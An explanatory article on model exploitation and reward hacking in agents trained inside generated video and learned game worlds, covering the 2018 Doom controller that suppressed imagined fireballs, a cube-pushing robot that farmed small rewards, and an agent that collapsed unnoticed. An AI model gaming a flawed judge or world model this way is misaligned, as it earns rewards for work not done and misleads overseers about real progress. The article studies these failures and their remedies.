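# Can agents exploit the generated video worlds they are trained in?

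## How an agent is trained inside generated video

A world model is a learned model that predicts what happens next, given what has happened so far and what an agent does. A video world model makes these predictions as video frames. Since 2018 researchers have trained agents inside world models, at first to play video games and more recently to control robots. A robot that practises on real hardware takes up an operator's time and wears out its parts. It also fails often in the early stages, which can cause damage on real hardware but not in generated video.

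Researchers use reinforcement learning to train a policy, the rule, usually a neural network, by which an agent chooses its actions. The policy attempts a task many times, each attempt receives a score, and the training algorithm makes the actions that led to good scores more likely. The training is useful only if the policy transfers, meaning that it also performs well in the real environment or the original game. Generated video is a prediction and can be wrong. If the video shows a success that the same actions would not produce in reality, training still makes those actions more likely.

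### One training step

In *World-Gymnast*, Sharma, Sun and colleagues (2026) trained a robot arm's policy in this way, using a set-up with all the usual parts. The vision-language-action policy takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs movements. Training starts from a single image, such as one of a table with a carrot and a plate on it, and an instruction to put the carrot on the plate.

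The policy outputs a short series of arm movements. The video world model takes the image and those movements and generates the frames that should follow, without any physical arm or objects. The policy receives the new frames as if they came from a camera and outputs its next movements. This repeats for up to 40 steps. One such run of a policy, in the real environment or inside a world model, is called a rollout.

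A judge model then scores the rollout on whether, or how far, the agent completed the task. Sharma and colleagues used GPT-4o, a general-purpose OpenAI model that accepts images, and had it return yes or no. The reward is 1 for yes and 0 for no.

A single reward means little by itself, so the algorithm compares. It runs the policy eight times from the same image and instruction, with some randomness in the choice of movements so that the runs differ. For each rollout it then computes

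advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group.

Suppose two of the eight rollouts score 1 and the rest score 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.46, so each success gets an advantage of about +1.6 and each failure about −0.5. The update makes every movement in the two successful rollouts more probable and every movement in the six failures less probable. Because all movements in a rollout share the same advantage, the algorithm cannot distinguish the movement that caused the success from the others. If all eight rollouts succeed or all eight fail, their scores are identical and the algorithm discards the group.

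Other projects change parts of this loop. *World-VLA-Loop* (2026) describes a video model that predicts the reward together with the frames, which removes the need for a separate judge. In *Coupled Local and Global World Models for Efficient First Order RL*, Amigo, Khorrambakht and colleagues (2026) trained a small classifier on frames labelled by a person and used it as the judge for two of their robots. With either change, everything the policy experiences after the starting image is still the output of neural networks, including the judgment of whether it succeeded.

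The older alternative is a simulator that programmers write by hand. It keeps a list of objects with their positions, speeds and shapes, applies the same rules of motion to that list at every step, and then draws the picture from it, so a box behind the robot still has coordinates. Simulators also get reality wrong, often in friction and surface textures, and an agent can come to rely on those errors too. But a simulator is consistent with its own rules, which is what Amigo and colleagues mean when they call it exact by construction.

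To make a conventional simulator, someone has to model every object and build every scene. Some things are almost impossible to model, and Amigo and colleagues give bags of gravel and the folding of a T-shirt as examples. A video world model needs recorded footage and a starting image instead, but it doesn't keep a list of the objects in the scene as a simulator does.

### Where the errors come from

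In this field, a hallucination is a mismatch between what the world model shows and what the same actions would cause in the real environment. *PlayWorld* (Yin, Mei et al., 2026) lists the typical ones in robot video: objects that duplicate when a gripper closes on them, or that appear, vanish or deform oddly on contact. The kind that matters most for training is hallucinated success, a rollout in which the world model shows the task completed although the same actions would fail in reality.

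A video world model keeps no list of the objects in a scene. A box is a pattern in recent frames (or in a compressed version of them), and it persists only as long as the network keeps predicting it. The network predicts each new frame from a limited stretch of past frames, called its context window. For a task in which a four-legged robot pushes a cube across a room, the main model of Amigo and colleagues had a window of up to 96 frames, or about 19 seconds at the task's five commands per second. If the cube stays out of view for longer than that, no record of its position remains in the window. In a test that began with the cube hidden and no earlier frames, a smaller model from the same project made a cube appear from nowhere.

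Errors also grow as the video gets longer, a problem called drift. After the first few steps, the model generates new frames from its own earlier frames, so a slightly misplaced gripper in one frame becomes the starting point for the next. *WoVR* (Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) measured drift by generating video for recorded robot actions and comparing it with the recorded footage. On LPIPS, a measure of how different two images look (lower is better), the paper's own model went from 0.047 over 128 frames to 0.091 over 512, while a rival, Cosmos-Predict2, went from 0.164 to 0.315. But all three rival models scored better over 512 frames than over 128 on FVD, which compares the statistics of whole clips. Neither measure checks whether the carrot ended up on the plate, so a clip can score well and still show the wrong outcome.

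Most robot recordings are demonstrations, in which a person steers the robot through a task and usually completes it. A model trained on thousands of successful grasps has few examples of near misses to learn from, so when a gripper closes a centimetre to the side of an object, the model may still show the gripper lifting it. Yin and colleagues took models trained on human-collected footage, tested them on real action sequences that included missed grasps and slips, and report that hallucinated success was the most common failure. Their remedy is play data, which consists of recordings of a robot interacting with objects in varied ways, including failures, rather than demonstrating one task.

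More footage does not fully solve the problem, because the policy keeps changing. At the start of training, its movements resemble those in the recordings. Each update shifts them, and eventually the policy makes a movement that the footage never contained, so the world model's prediction is a guess. Jiang and colleagues attribute compounding error to this shift and to the feeding of generated frames back into the model. Drift grows with the length of a rollout regardless of what the policy is trying to do, but the reward determines which unfamiliar movements the policy shifts toward. If the world model predicts too good an outcome for one of these movements, training will produce more of that movement.

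### Model exploitation and reward hacking

When that happens the result is model exploitation: a policy gains reward inside the world model through the model's errors, without a matching gain in the real environment. *RENEW* (2026), a paper on repairing such errors, has nearly the same definition, artificially high returns that do not transfer. Imagine a robot that has to pick up a box. It moves its hand into a lifting pose some distance away, and in the next generated frame the box has jumped into the hand. The judge looks at the video, finds a box in a hand, and returns a yes. The judge has made no mistake. The video is false. (The example is not far-fetched, since a humanoid robot's policy found almost exactly this trick.)

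Reward hacking occurs when a policy gains reward through a flaw in the reward or the judge, whether or not the predicted world is accurate. The cube-pushing robot of Amigo and colleagues is a plausible example. Its reward model gave a reward of 10 to frames in which the cube reached the goal, and 1 to other frames that resembled a demonstration of the task. One training algorithm, PPO, settled on a policy that approached the cube, backed away and approached again, collecting the small reward each time. Amigo and colleagues describe this as a poor local solution, and got past it by doubling the length of the practice episodes from 64 steps to 128. The behaviour doesn't depend on false video, because the same reward model would also reward a real robot for repeatedly approaching a real cube and retreating.

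One way to tell the two apart is to run the policy on the real robot and give the real footage to the same judge. If the score drops sharply, the false reward came from the world model. If the score stays high even though the task remains undone, the reward function is the source. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) formalizes the parallel between the two problems. Exploitation is possible when two models of the world rank a pair of policies in opposite orders, and reward hacking is possible when two reward functions do.

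Both terms can apply to a real case. For example, a smeared, half-dissolved object in a late frame may lead the judge to answer yes when it would never do so for a clean image. Sharma and colleagues warn that, in their own system, the judge may give wrong verdicts and policies may exploit what they call hallucinated physics.

### Which flaws an agent can use

An agent can exploit a flaw in generated video only if its actions can trigger the flaw, the flaw recurs when they do, and the score goes up as a result. Most visual glitches fail at least one of these conditions, which may be why training works despite them. This reasoning is based on the structure of the training loop, not on experiments.

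A shimmering background recurs whatever the arm does and doesn't affect the judge's score, so it cancels out when the algorithm compares rollouts. If a bowl changes colour whenever the arm passes in front of it, the policy can trigger the change reliably, but the change brings no extra reward.

Random false successes reward the policy for attempts that failed. Suppose one failed rollout in ten appears to succeed by chance. A grasp that really works 60% of the time then seems to work 64% of the time, and a clumsier one that works 30% of the time seems to work 37%. The gap narrows from 30 points to 27, so training becomes a little slower and noisier, but the better grasp still scores higher and the policy still moves towards it.

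Glitches that lower the score can distort a policy without giving it anything to exploit. If the box tends to vanish when the hand comes from the left, the policy will learn to come from the right. That habit may be pointless in reality, but it is not a false success. Consistent with this, Sharma and colleagues note visible artifacts in their generated video but report that their policies transferred well to the real robot. They did not test which artifacts would have mattered.

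The jumping box meets all three conditions. To see how it affects training, suppose the policy can try the task in two ways. An ordinary grasp succeeds 60% of the time, both in the world model and in reality. A certain hand pose, which makes the box jump into the hand, succeeds 90% of the time in the world model but never in reality.

Suppose the policy makes 20 rollouts and uses each method in half of them. The ten honest grasps give six successes and the ten poses give nine, so the average reward is 15 out of 20, or 0.75. Honest grasps average 0.60 and poses average 0.90. Subtracting the group average and dividing by the standard deviation of about 0.44 gives honest grasps an average advantage of −0.34 and poses one of +0.34. The update therefore makes the only method that works in reality less probable, and the next rounds reduce its probability further. If the policy uses the pose in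 a share *q* of its attempts, its success rate is 0.6 + 0.3*q* in the model and 0.6 × (1 − *q*) in reality.

| Share of attempts that use the pose | Success in the world model | Success in reality |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 60% | 60% |
| 10% | 63% | 54% |
| 50% | 75% | 30% |
| 90% | 87% | 6% |
| 100% | 90% | 0% |

The policy does not need to start near the middle of this table. If it finds the pose in one attempt out of a hundred, about 7.7% of groups of eight rollouts will contain it. Training uses many groups, and Sharma and colleagues, like most people who train policies this way, deliberately add randomness to the policy's choices so that it tries methods it rarely uses. This helps it find the pose as well as better grasps.

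The pose's real success rate, zero, did not affect the update. Training compared the pose's 90% with the honest grasp's 60%, both measured inside the model, and would have done the same if the pose worked in reality every time. A better honest grasp could have saved the policy. At 95% it would beat the pose, and training would drop the pose without anyone noticing the flaw. So the same flaw may be harmless on an easy task but ruinous on a hard one. The example keeps the honest grasp at 60%, whereas actual training would improve it, and the outcome may then depend on which method has the higher success rate early on.

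Someone who watched only the score inside the model would see it rise from 60% to 90% and conclude that training was going well. Ten trials on the real robot would be enough to correct that. A policy that still grasped successfully 60% of the time would fail all ten in only about one in ten thousand such tests, while the policy at the bottom of the table would fail all ten every time.

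## The 2018 Doom agent that exploited its own learned game

The first well-known case of model exploitation in a generated world involved the shooter Doom. In March 2018 David Ha, then at Google Brain, and Jürgen Schmidhuber, of the Swiss AI Lab IDSIA, trained an agent to play a level of Doom without access to the real game during training. *World Models* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018) described the experiment, and a conference version, *Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution*, followed later that year.

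In the level, Take Cover, monsters on the far side of a room throw fireballs at the player, which can move left, move right or stand still. The player earns one point for each time step it survives. A game stops after 2,100 steps, or about a minute. A player has solved the level if it survives more than 750 steps on average over 100 games. A player that moves at random lasts about 210 steps, or six seconds.

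### A compressor, a predictor and a small controller

The system had three parts. The first, a compressor, was a variational autoencoder that reduced each 64-by-64-pixel frame to 64 numbers, from which it could redraw the frame approximately. The second, a predictor, was a recurrent network, which carries a memory from one step to the next. This memory, called the hidden state, consisted of 1,024 numbers. The predictor used the current 64 numbers, the hidden state and the player's action to calculate probabilities for the next 64 numbers and for the player dying. If the probability of death exceeded 50%, the imagined game ended.

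The controller is the policy. It multiplies each of its 1,088 inputs by a weight and adds up the results, and the total determines whether the player goes left, goes right or stays. It is much smaller than the compressor, which has about 4.4 million parameters, and the predictor, which has about 1.7 million.

Ha and Schmidhuber recorded 10,000 games of random play and trained the compressor on the frames, then the predictor on the compressed recordings. After that the controller played only inside the predictor. Nothing had to draw a picture during this stage, because the predictor's 64 numbers went straight to the controller and back into the predictor. (Later learned copies of Doom, such as GameNGen, generate the frames themselves.)

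An evolutionary algorithm called CMA-ES set the controller's weights. In each generation, it had 64 versions of the controller play 16 imagined games each, then shifted the next generation towards the versions that had survived longest. CMA-ES differs from the method Sharma and colleagues used on their robot arm, but both compare policies only by their scores inside the world model.

### Fireballs that went out

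In early experiments, the controller found a way of moving that kept the imagined monsters from firing at all in some games. When a fireball did begin to form, the controller moved in a way that put it out, "as if it has superpowers", according to the first version of the paper. These movements have no such effect in the real level. They raised the survival score by changing the network's predictions, so a controller that relied on them had not learned to dodge.

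The predictor was vulnerable partly because it learned from recordings of random play. Random players die after a few seconds on average, so it had seen few long games and little deliberate dodging. It also could not keep the number of monsters constant. Ha and Schmidhuber note that a policy that exploits a learned model usually fails in the real environment because it visits situations far from the training data, where the model is wrong.

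Ha and Schmidhuber also point to the controller's inputs. Of the 1,088 inputs, 64 came from the current picture and the other 1,024 (94%) were the predictor's hidden state, which they compare to the internal memory of a game engine. Each action changed the hidden state, and the controller could read the result at the next step. Evolution could therefore find weights that steered the predictor towards states that led to no fireballs. In the real game, the predictor still supplies its hidden state but no longer determines what the monsters do.

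Hiding this memory, the hidden state, from the controller would have removed useful information about what was likely to happen next. In the same paper's car-racing experiment, where the controller trained in the real game, it scored 906 with the hidden state and 632 without it. Ha and Schmidhuber did not report a Doom controller trained without the hidden state, so nobody knows how much the exploit depended on it. The robot policy of Sharma and colleagues receives generated frames but no hidden state, so it cannot exploit the hidden state directly, though it can still exploit errors that appear in the frames.

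The case became a standard example. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* credits it and a 2019 paper by Janner and colleagues with helping to establish the term "model exploitation", although researchers had written about exploiting uncertain models since at least 1996. In *AI Finds A Way*, a collection of 26 anecdotes about unexpected AI behaviour, Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) group it with simulated hide-and-seek players that used a quirk of a physics engine to surf on boxes. Their account relies on the 2018 paper and adds no measurements.

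### The temperature experiment

Ha and Schmidhuber countered the exploit by making the imagined game less predictable. For each of the 64 numbers that describe the next frame, their predictor outputs five weighted bell curves. The program picks one curve at random according to the weights and draws a value from it. A setting called temperature controls how random this draw is.

Temperature raises each weight to the power of one divided by the temperature, then rescales the weights to add up to 1. As a simplified example, suppose the model made a single choice between firing a fireball, with a weight of 10%, and waiting, with a weight of 90%. At a temperature of 1, these weights don't change. At 0.5 the chance of firing drops to 1.2%, and at 0.1 to about one in 3.5 billion. At 1.3 it rises to 15.6%. Lower temperatures also narrow the bell curves and higher ones widen them, so at high settings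 fireballs wander and the player sometimes dies for no visible reason.

Ha and Schmidhuber trained controllers at five temperatures and tested them over 100 games in the real level. The table gives the average number of steps survived, with the standard deviation across games.

| Temperature | In the real game | Inside the world model |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 193 ± 58 | 2086 ± 140 |
| 0.50 | 196 ± 50 | 2060 ± 277 |
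| 1.00 | 868 ± 511 | 1145 ± 690 |
| 1.15 | 1092 ± 556 | 918 ± 546 |
| 1.30 | 753 ± 139 | 732 ± 269 |
| Random movements | 210 ± 108 | – |
| Best earlier leaderboard entry | 820 ± 58 | – |

At a temperature of 0.10, the controller survived almost to the end of every imagined game but did no better than random movement in the real one. At that temperature the predictor almost always takes the most likely option, and the monsters fail to fire whatever the player does. The fireball trick therefore did not cause the high score, though this row is often read as the trick's greatest success. Every controller scores close to the maximum, so evolution has almost no differences in score to select on, and the winner has learned nothing about dodging. At 0.50 the predictor still had difficulty generating fireballs, which probably explains the near-perfect score there too.

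At a temperature of 1.00, where the program uses the predictor's odds unchanged, the controller passed the 750-step mark. It did better at 1.15, and the real game was easier than the imagined one. At 1.30 the imagined game was so hard that the controller learned less, and its score in the real game barely passed 750. But its results varied much less from game to game, which Ha and Schmidhuber interpret as a less risky strategy.

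### How far randomness protects

Randomness makes exploits that need precision less reliable. Suppose that putting out a fireball takes ten favorable predictions in a row. If each prediction is favorable 99% of the time, the trick works in about 90% of attempts. If noise lowers that figure to 90%, the trick works in only about 35%. Ordinary dodging suffers less, because the controller can see where the fireball has gone and adjust.

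The noise doesn't remove the flaw from the network, though, and an agent can still exploit some flaws despite it. In the previous section's example, the robot's false lifting pose worked 90% of the time in the world model, while a real grasp worked 60% of the time. If noise cut these rates to 70% and 55%, training would still favour the false pose. Noise also doesn't help with errors the model makes regardless of what the agent does, unless it happens to correct them.

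The table is weaker evidence for added randomness than it first appears. Most of the rise in real scores, from 196 to 868, comes between 0.50 and 1.00, where raising the temperature only restores the odds the predictor had learned. Only two settings add randomness beyond that, and one scored 224 steps above the 1.00 result while the other scored 115 below it. With 100 test games per setting, the gain of 224 is about three standard errors, so luck in the test games is an unlikely explanation. Luck in training is harder to exclude, because the table appears to show one trained controller per temperature. Ha and Schmidhuber also did not count how often controllers extinguished fireballs at each setting, which would have directly tested whether added randomness reduced the exploit.

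Choosing the temperature using only scores from inside the world model would have meant picking 0.10, which did worst in the real game. Ha and Schmidhuber treat temperature as a setting to tune, and they needed scores from the real game to find that 1.15 was best. Those scores are easy to collect for Doom, where 100 games of 1,092 steps take less than an hour of play. For a robot, each candidate temperature would need its own training run and its own batch of physical trials, which training in a world model is meant to avoid.

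### What later tests found

The best temperature varied even for the original system. Ha's guide to reproducing the results, *world models experiments* (2018), gives 1.25 as the setting in the released code, compared with 1.15 in the paper. The guide gives an expected average of more than 900 steps in the real game.

Wellmer and Kwok (2021), in *Dropout's Dream Land*, returned to the same Doom level and report in a footnote, without details, that they could not reproduce the temperature results. Their version of the world model without temperature adjustment scored 849 over 1,000 real games, close to the 868 in the 2018 table. They therefore replicated the finding that a controller can learn the level inside an ordinary learned copy, but not the improvement from raising the temperature.

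Wellmer and Kwok objected that temperature still gives the controller only one world, however uncertain. They wanted many slightly different worlds, so that a trick that worked in one would fail in the next. They created these with little extra computation by using dropout, which switches off a random selection of a network's units. They trained the predictor with 5% of units off and, while the controller was being trained, switched off a new 10% at every step. The controller then survived 933 steps in the real game, 84 more than with their plain model but fewer than the 1,092 that Ha and Schmidhuber reported.

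The gain was larger in the car-racing game, where the predictor was less accurate. A controller trained entirely inside the plain model scored 399 in the real game, and one trained with dropout scored 625. Wellmer and Kwok also tested adding simple noise to the compressed frames. Slight noise raised the score to 455, while heavy noise cut it to 147.

Dropout made the predictor's forecasts less accurate, yet the controller improved. Wellmer and Kwok suspect that the plain model was easier to exploit. The scores fit that explanation, but Wellmer and Kwok did not identify particular exploits and show that dropout removed them. One of their comparisons casts doubt on the idea that variety alone prevents exploitation. When they changed which units were switched off only once per game, the controller still met many different worlds, but it scored 786 in Doom, below the plain model. They attribute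 the advantage of changing units at every step to the far larger number of worlds this creates, but the constant changes could also help by interrupting an exploit partway through.

Extra randomness was not necessary to pass the 750-step mark. *Learning to Simulate Dynamic Environments with GameGAN* (2020) reports that an agent trained in a different kind of learned Doom also solved the level, with an average of 765 steps, just above the mark. That game's generator doesn't output probabilities, so the temperature method does not readily apply to it.

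Adding noise to simulators is an older idea than learned worlds. In the 1990s, Jakobi, Husbands and Harvey, in *Noise and The Reality Gap*, tested how noise in a hand-written simulator affected controllers for a small two-wheeled robot. *Bridging the gap between robot simulations and reality* summarises this and related work as showing that controllers do best when the simulator is about as noisy as the real world, and that when an exact match is impossible, too much noise is better than too little. The Doom table fits that rule, since results were very poor at a temperature of 0.50 but mediocre at 1.30. The car-racing result is a reason not to rely on the rule, because heavy noise there did more harm than adding none.

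Ha and Schmidhuber also proposed a way to correct the predictor's errors. The controller would play in the real environment, and the predictor would train on recordings of that play before the controller practised again. If a controller tried to extinguish fireballs in real Doom, the recordings would show the fireballs still flying, and the predictor could learn from that. *Exploring the limits of Hierarchical World Models in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes this kind of correction as the usual outcome when an agent keeps collecting real data. Ha and Schmidhuber did not use this method for Doom, where one round of recordings of random play was enough to solve the level, but they expected harder tasks to require it.

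## GameNGen, DIAMOND and Dreamer 4 as learned copies of games

Ha and Schmidhuber could tell that the fireball trick was false because they could compare it with the real Doom. Later learned copies of games generate much better pictures and can also be compared with the originals. GameNGen, from Google, imitates Doom. DIAMOND, from the universities of Geneva and Edinburgh and Microsoft Research, imitates Atari games, and Dreamer 4, from Google DeepMind, imitates Minecraft. DIAMOND and Dreamer 4 trained agents inside their models and scored them in the real games. Those scores show directly whether the training transferred, but they are weaker evidence of whether the agents exploited the models.

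### GameNGen's three seconds of memory

*Diffusion Models Are Real-Time Game Engines* (Valevski, Leviathan and colleagues, 2024) describes GameNGen, a learned version of Doom meant for people to play, not for training agents. Human players couldn't easily supply enough footage, so the researchers first trained an agent on the real game for 50 million steps. They recorded its play throughout training, from its first random moves to its most skilled play, and trained GameNGen on 70 million examples from these recordings.

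GameNGen is a diffusion model, which starts each picture as pure noise and removes the noise in steps. Valevski and colleagues took Stable Diffusion 1.4, a public model that turns text into pictures, and replaced the text with the player's key presses. The model also receives the previous 64 frames. It needs only four denoising steps per frame, so it can run the game at 20 frames per second on a single Google AI chip.

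Without a countermeasure, the picture deteriorated after 20 to 30 frames even when the player stood still. Valevski and colleagues therefore added random noise to the past frames during training, and the network learned to correct faulty frames instead of building on them. This noise keeps the picture stable but, unlike the temperature setting in the 2018 experiment, does not make a trick less reliable.

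A context window of 64 frames covers 3.2 seconds at 20 frames per second. Health, ammunition and weapons last much longer because Doom shows them at the bottom of the screen, and the model can carry them over from one frame to the next. Doom has no such display for monsters behind the player. The model can sometimes infer from the health and ammunition counts whether the player has already cleared an area, but Valevski and colleagues acknowledge that these inferences can be wrong. For example, if the player keeps shooting, an enemy may appear, because the agent in the recordings usually shot when enemies were there.

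A longer memory hardly changed the measured picture quality. Models given 4 past frames scored 22.26 on PSNR, which compares images pixel by pixel (higher is better), and models given 64 scored 22.36. But PSNR can miss the errors that a short memory causes. For example, a monster that should be waiting behind a door takes up no pixels until the door opens.

Human raters had trouble telling GameNGen from real Doom. Ten raters saw 130 short clips of GameNGen next to clips of the real game and had to pick the real one. They were right 58% of the time with 1.6-second clips and 60% with 3.2-second clips, where guessing would give 50%. In another 150 comparisons, using three-second clips taken after five to ten minutes of play, they were right 50% of the time. Valevski and colleagues say they could often spot the real game within seconds themselves, because they knew GameNGen's weaknesses. The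 raters only watched clips, whereas an agent in training would act and could trigger errors that the clips didn't show.

The agent that supplied the footage did not explore every location or interaction, and the GameNGen paper also reports that the model makes mistakes in the places the agent missed. A version trained only on random play, as in the 2018 experiment, did worse after three seconds of generated video, with a PSNR of 16.84 against 19.02 for the version trained on the agent's play. The gap was largest at a medium distance from the starting position.

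Valevski and colleagues describe only one agent, which played the real Doom to collect footage. They did not train an agent inside GameNGen, so any claim that one could exploit it is an inference from its defects. The enemy that appears after repeated shooting is a good candidate for exploitation. A policy rewarded for each kill could stand in an empty corridor and fire until the model generated an enemy to kill. But it is unknown how reliably the flaw recurs, and each shot uses ammunition, which GameNGen tracks. GameNGen also outputs no rewards, so someone would first have to add a model that infers them from the picture.

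### DIAMOND's scores in real Atari games

In *Diffusion for World Modeling*, Alonso, Jelley and colleagues (2024) trained agents inside a diffusion model. They used a standard benchmark of 26 Atari games that limits an agent to 100,000 actions in each real game, or about two hours of play. The agent played the real game for 100 steps, the world model trained on everything recorded so far, and the policy then practised inside the world model. This cycle ran 1,000 times per game. The policy learned only from generated frames, but new recordings from the real game kept correcting the world model, as Ha and Schmidhuber had proposed for harder tasks.

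The model generates each frame from the last four frames and actions, in three denoising steps. A separate network predicts the reward and whether the game has ended. Each practice run lasts only 15 steps, about one second of play, and another network then estimates how much reward would have followed. Such short runs leave little time for drift, and an exploit must either earn reward within that second or inflate the estimate.

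Alonso and colleagues report scores from the real games, along with a version that puts all games on one scale:

human-normalised score = (agent's score − random player's score) ÷ (human's score − random player's score).

Scores are scaled so that a random player gets 0 and the human reference player gets 1. DIAMOND averaged 1.46, at the time the best result for agents trained entirely inside a world model, and beat the human in 11 of the 26 games. A few high scores, such as 7.2 in Boxing, raise that average. The average of the middle half of the results was 0.64.

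The table compares some of the scores with those of IRIS, an earlier world model that builds its frames from a limited set of symbols. The last column shows scores from a cruder version of DIAMOND that used one denoising step instead of three. Alonso and colleagues tried this version on DIAMOND's ten best games.

| Game | Random player | Human | IRIS | DIAMOND | DIAMOND, one step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
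| Asterix | 210 | 8,503 | 854 | 3,699 | 6,687 |
| Boxing | 0.1 | 12.1 | 70.1 | 86.9 | 41.9 |
| Breakout | 1.7 | 30.5 | 83.7 | 132.5 | 50.8 |
| Road Runner | 12 | 7,845 | 9,615 | 20,673 | 5,084 |
| Battle Zone | 2,360 | 37,188 | 13,074 | 4,702 | – |
| Bank Heist | 14 | 753 | 53 | 20 | – |

Alonso and colleagues compared DIAMOND's video with that of IRIS to explain DIAMOND's lead in some games. In the IRIS version of Asterix, an enemy turned into a reward, back into an enemy, and into a reward again over three successive frames. In Breakout, the bricks and the score changed between frames without cause. The small blue dots that the player collects in Road Runner did too. DIAMOND's clips had none of these faults, and its agents scored higher in all three games.

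Alonso and colleagues infer that errors of a few pixels made good play harder to learn. The two systems used similar agents, which supports this inference. But the clips came from models trained separately on recordings of expert play, not from the models in which the agents had practised. Nobody removed the flicker from IRIS to see whether its scores rose, either. Even if Alonso and colleagues are right, the flicker was probably not an exploit. Nothing in the clips suggests that the player's actions caused the change, so a policy would get contradictory signals about what to chase.

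The single-step version of DIAMOND is a more direct test, because the agent and the kind of training data stay the same and only the quality of the frames changes. Scores fell in seven of the ten games. In Boxing, the cause is visible in the video. The opponent's next move is unpredictable, and a single denoising step produces a blurred average of the possibilities, so the agent trains against a blurred opponent. In Breakout, single-step video had looked stable over 1,000 frames, yet the score fell by more than half. In Asterix, the game with the most striking example of flicker, the single-step agent scored almost twice as much as the standard one. The single-step results come from one training run per game, against five for the standard version, so individual differences may be luck. Still, they are a reason not to judge a training world by how it looks.

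The group also built a copy of the shooter *Counter-Strike: Global Offensive* from 87 hours of recorded human play. In this copy, the player can jump again in mid-air, because people rarely try that in the real game and the recordings contain too few failed attempts. When the player walks up to a wall, the model may lose the player's location and generate another part of the map. In a smaller model of the same game, looking straight at the ground could also move the player elsewhere. In a model of motorway driving, pressing "slow down" slowed all the other cars as well.

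An agent with the right reward could exploit any of these defects. A policy that had to reach a rooftop could climb through the air to get there, and a driving policy could brake to make the traffic around it stop. The defects are documented, but Alonso and colleagues trained no agents in these models, so the exploits are hypothetical, as they are for GameNGen.

### Dreamer 4 and recorded Minecraft

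The DIAMOND agents could still collect new experience in the real games, but Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025), in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, did not allow this for their agent, Dreamer 4. It learned from 2,541 hours of Minecraft that paid players had recorded for OpenAI, and it entered the real game only for testing. Its task was to find a diamond, which takes an experienced human about 20 minutes and some 24,000 mouse and keyboard actions.

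Dreamer 4's training had three stages. In the first, one network learned to compress video frames, and another, the world model, learned to predict the next compressed frame from earlier frames and actions. The world model generates each frame in four denoising steps and has a context window of 192 frames, or 9.6 seconds. In the second stage, Hafner and colleagues added a policy that learned to copy the recorded players and a reward model that learned to recognise when a player completed one of 20 tasks, such as mining iron ore or crafting a furnace. In the third stage, the policy practised inside the world model. Each rollout started from a moment in the recordings, and the reward model scored the generated frames.

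Two design choices should make the world model less likely to hallucinate success. Half of the training material consisted of sequences in which a player completed a task, so that the policy had enough examples of success. A world model trained on those sequences would predict success too often, so Hafner and colleagues trained its predictions only on the other half, drawn evenly from all the recordings, "to avoid optimistic generations". They also blocked the world model from using information about the agent's task. With that information, it might predict a diamond whatever the agent did, because people given the task of mining a diamond tend to find one.

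As another safeguard, the training algorithm penalised the policy during practice for moving away from a frozen copy of its earlier self, which imitated human players. The penalty depends on the KL divergence, a measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ. Hafner and colleagues added the penalty to keep the policy's behaviour reasonable. It should also discourage exploits that require strange movements, though not those that a person might find by chance in ordinary play. The algorithm also uses only the sign of each advantage, not its size, so a glitch that gave an enormous reward would count no more than a small real gain. The stated reason for this was to balance tasks with different rewards, not to prevent exploitation.

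Hafner and colleagues ran 1,000 hour-long episodes in the real game, all starting in new worlds with an empty inventory. The table gives the share of episodes in which the agent obtained each item, before and after the third stage.

| Item | Imitation only | After practice in the world model |
|---|---|---|
| Log | 99.6% | 99.1% |
| Stone pickaxe | 89.4% | 90.1% |
| Iron ore | 62.9% | 66.7% |
| Iron ingot | 27.8% | 39.5% |
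| Iron pickaxe | 16.9% | 29.0% |
| Diamond | 0.0% | 0.7% |

Practice inside the model improved the agent most on the harder steps. It also cut the average time to make an iron pickaxe, in successful attempts, from 17.0 to 13.3 minutes. The agent found only seven diamonds in 1,000 hours of play, but no previous agent had found one after learning only from recordings. A policy that had mainly learned to exploit the model would not have improved in these ways, so any false rewards it collected did not dominate its training.

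### What a person can test inside the model

Hafner and colleagues tested the world model separately by having a person play inside it. The player attempted 16 tasks, including building a wall, rowing a boat and using a furnace, and completed 14. The player completed five in the larger version of Oasis, an earlier Minecraft model, and none in another model called Lucid. Oasis failed at building tasks because, after the player had placed a few blocks, it filled in large structures that nobody had built.

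This defect counts as a failure when a person tests the model by trying to build a wall. But it could raise the score of an agent that is rewarded when a judge detects a wall, because putting three blocks in the right place might make the model generate the rest.

In the 14 successes, the player tried to do each task properly, and the model showed the correct result. Whether an agent can exploit the model depends on what the model shows when the agent does a task wrongly, which these successes don't test. In the real game, mining a diamond with a wooden pickaxe destroys the block and yields nothing. People who know this rarely do it, so the recordings probably contain few examples, and the model could plausibly show the diamond dropping anyway. A test for exploits would need tasks like this one, where the correct outcome is failure.

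Hafner and colleagues describe the model as "far from a full clone of the game", and name its short memory and its inaccurate inventory as the main faults. Items in the inventory are sometimes unclear or change over time. Many of the 20 tasks consist of obtaining an item, so an item that changed into the wanted one might earn a false reward, if the reward model accepted it. Whether this happened during training is unknown. The paper describes no exploited errors and no search for them. (A later project reused the Dreamer 4 architecture for a humanoid robot, whose policy did find an exploit.)

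### A 2026 agent that collapsed unnoticed inside its model

One successor did keep records of both worlds during training. In *Learning in Dreams, Winning in Reality*, Kieto (2026) trained a policy inside a learned copy of a team battle game. Two teams of five heroes fight over three lanes lined with towers, and a team wins by destroying the other's base. The copy predicts numbers, such as position and health, for each of 206 units, so it is not a video world model. Hand-written rules handle some events, such as the arrival of new troops. The paper is a single-author technical report with public code and logs.

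Practice runs lasted 1,400 steps, compared with DIAMOND's 15. The policy came to win about half of its real games on one side of the map, then fell to between zero and eight wins out of 60 within four to six updates. This happened repeatedly, and a much lower learning rate did not help. None of Kieto's measurements inside the model revealed the decline. During it, the correlation between real wins and the reward inside the model was only 0.23, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is none. Real kills and deaths followed real wins closely, with correlations of 0.84 and 0.82, because the policy had stopped fighting.

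The model gave too much experience for safe play. Experience counts towards the reward, and the reward function also penalised deaths, so avoiding fights earned a high reward in the copy but lost games in the original. When Kieto removed the penalty for deaths, the collapse came about ten updates later. When he instead penalised the policy for moving away from an earlier version of itself, much as Hafner and colleagues did, the collapse did not occur. He ran each variant only once, but the result is some evidence that this kind of penalty matters. Hafner and colleagues report no run without their penalty.

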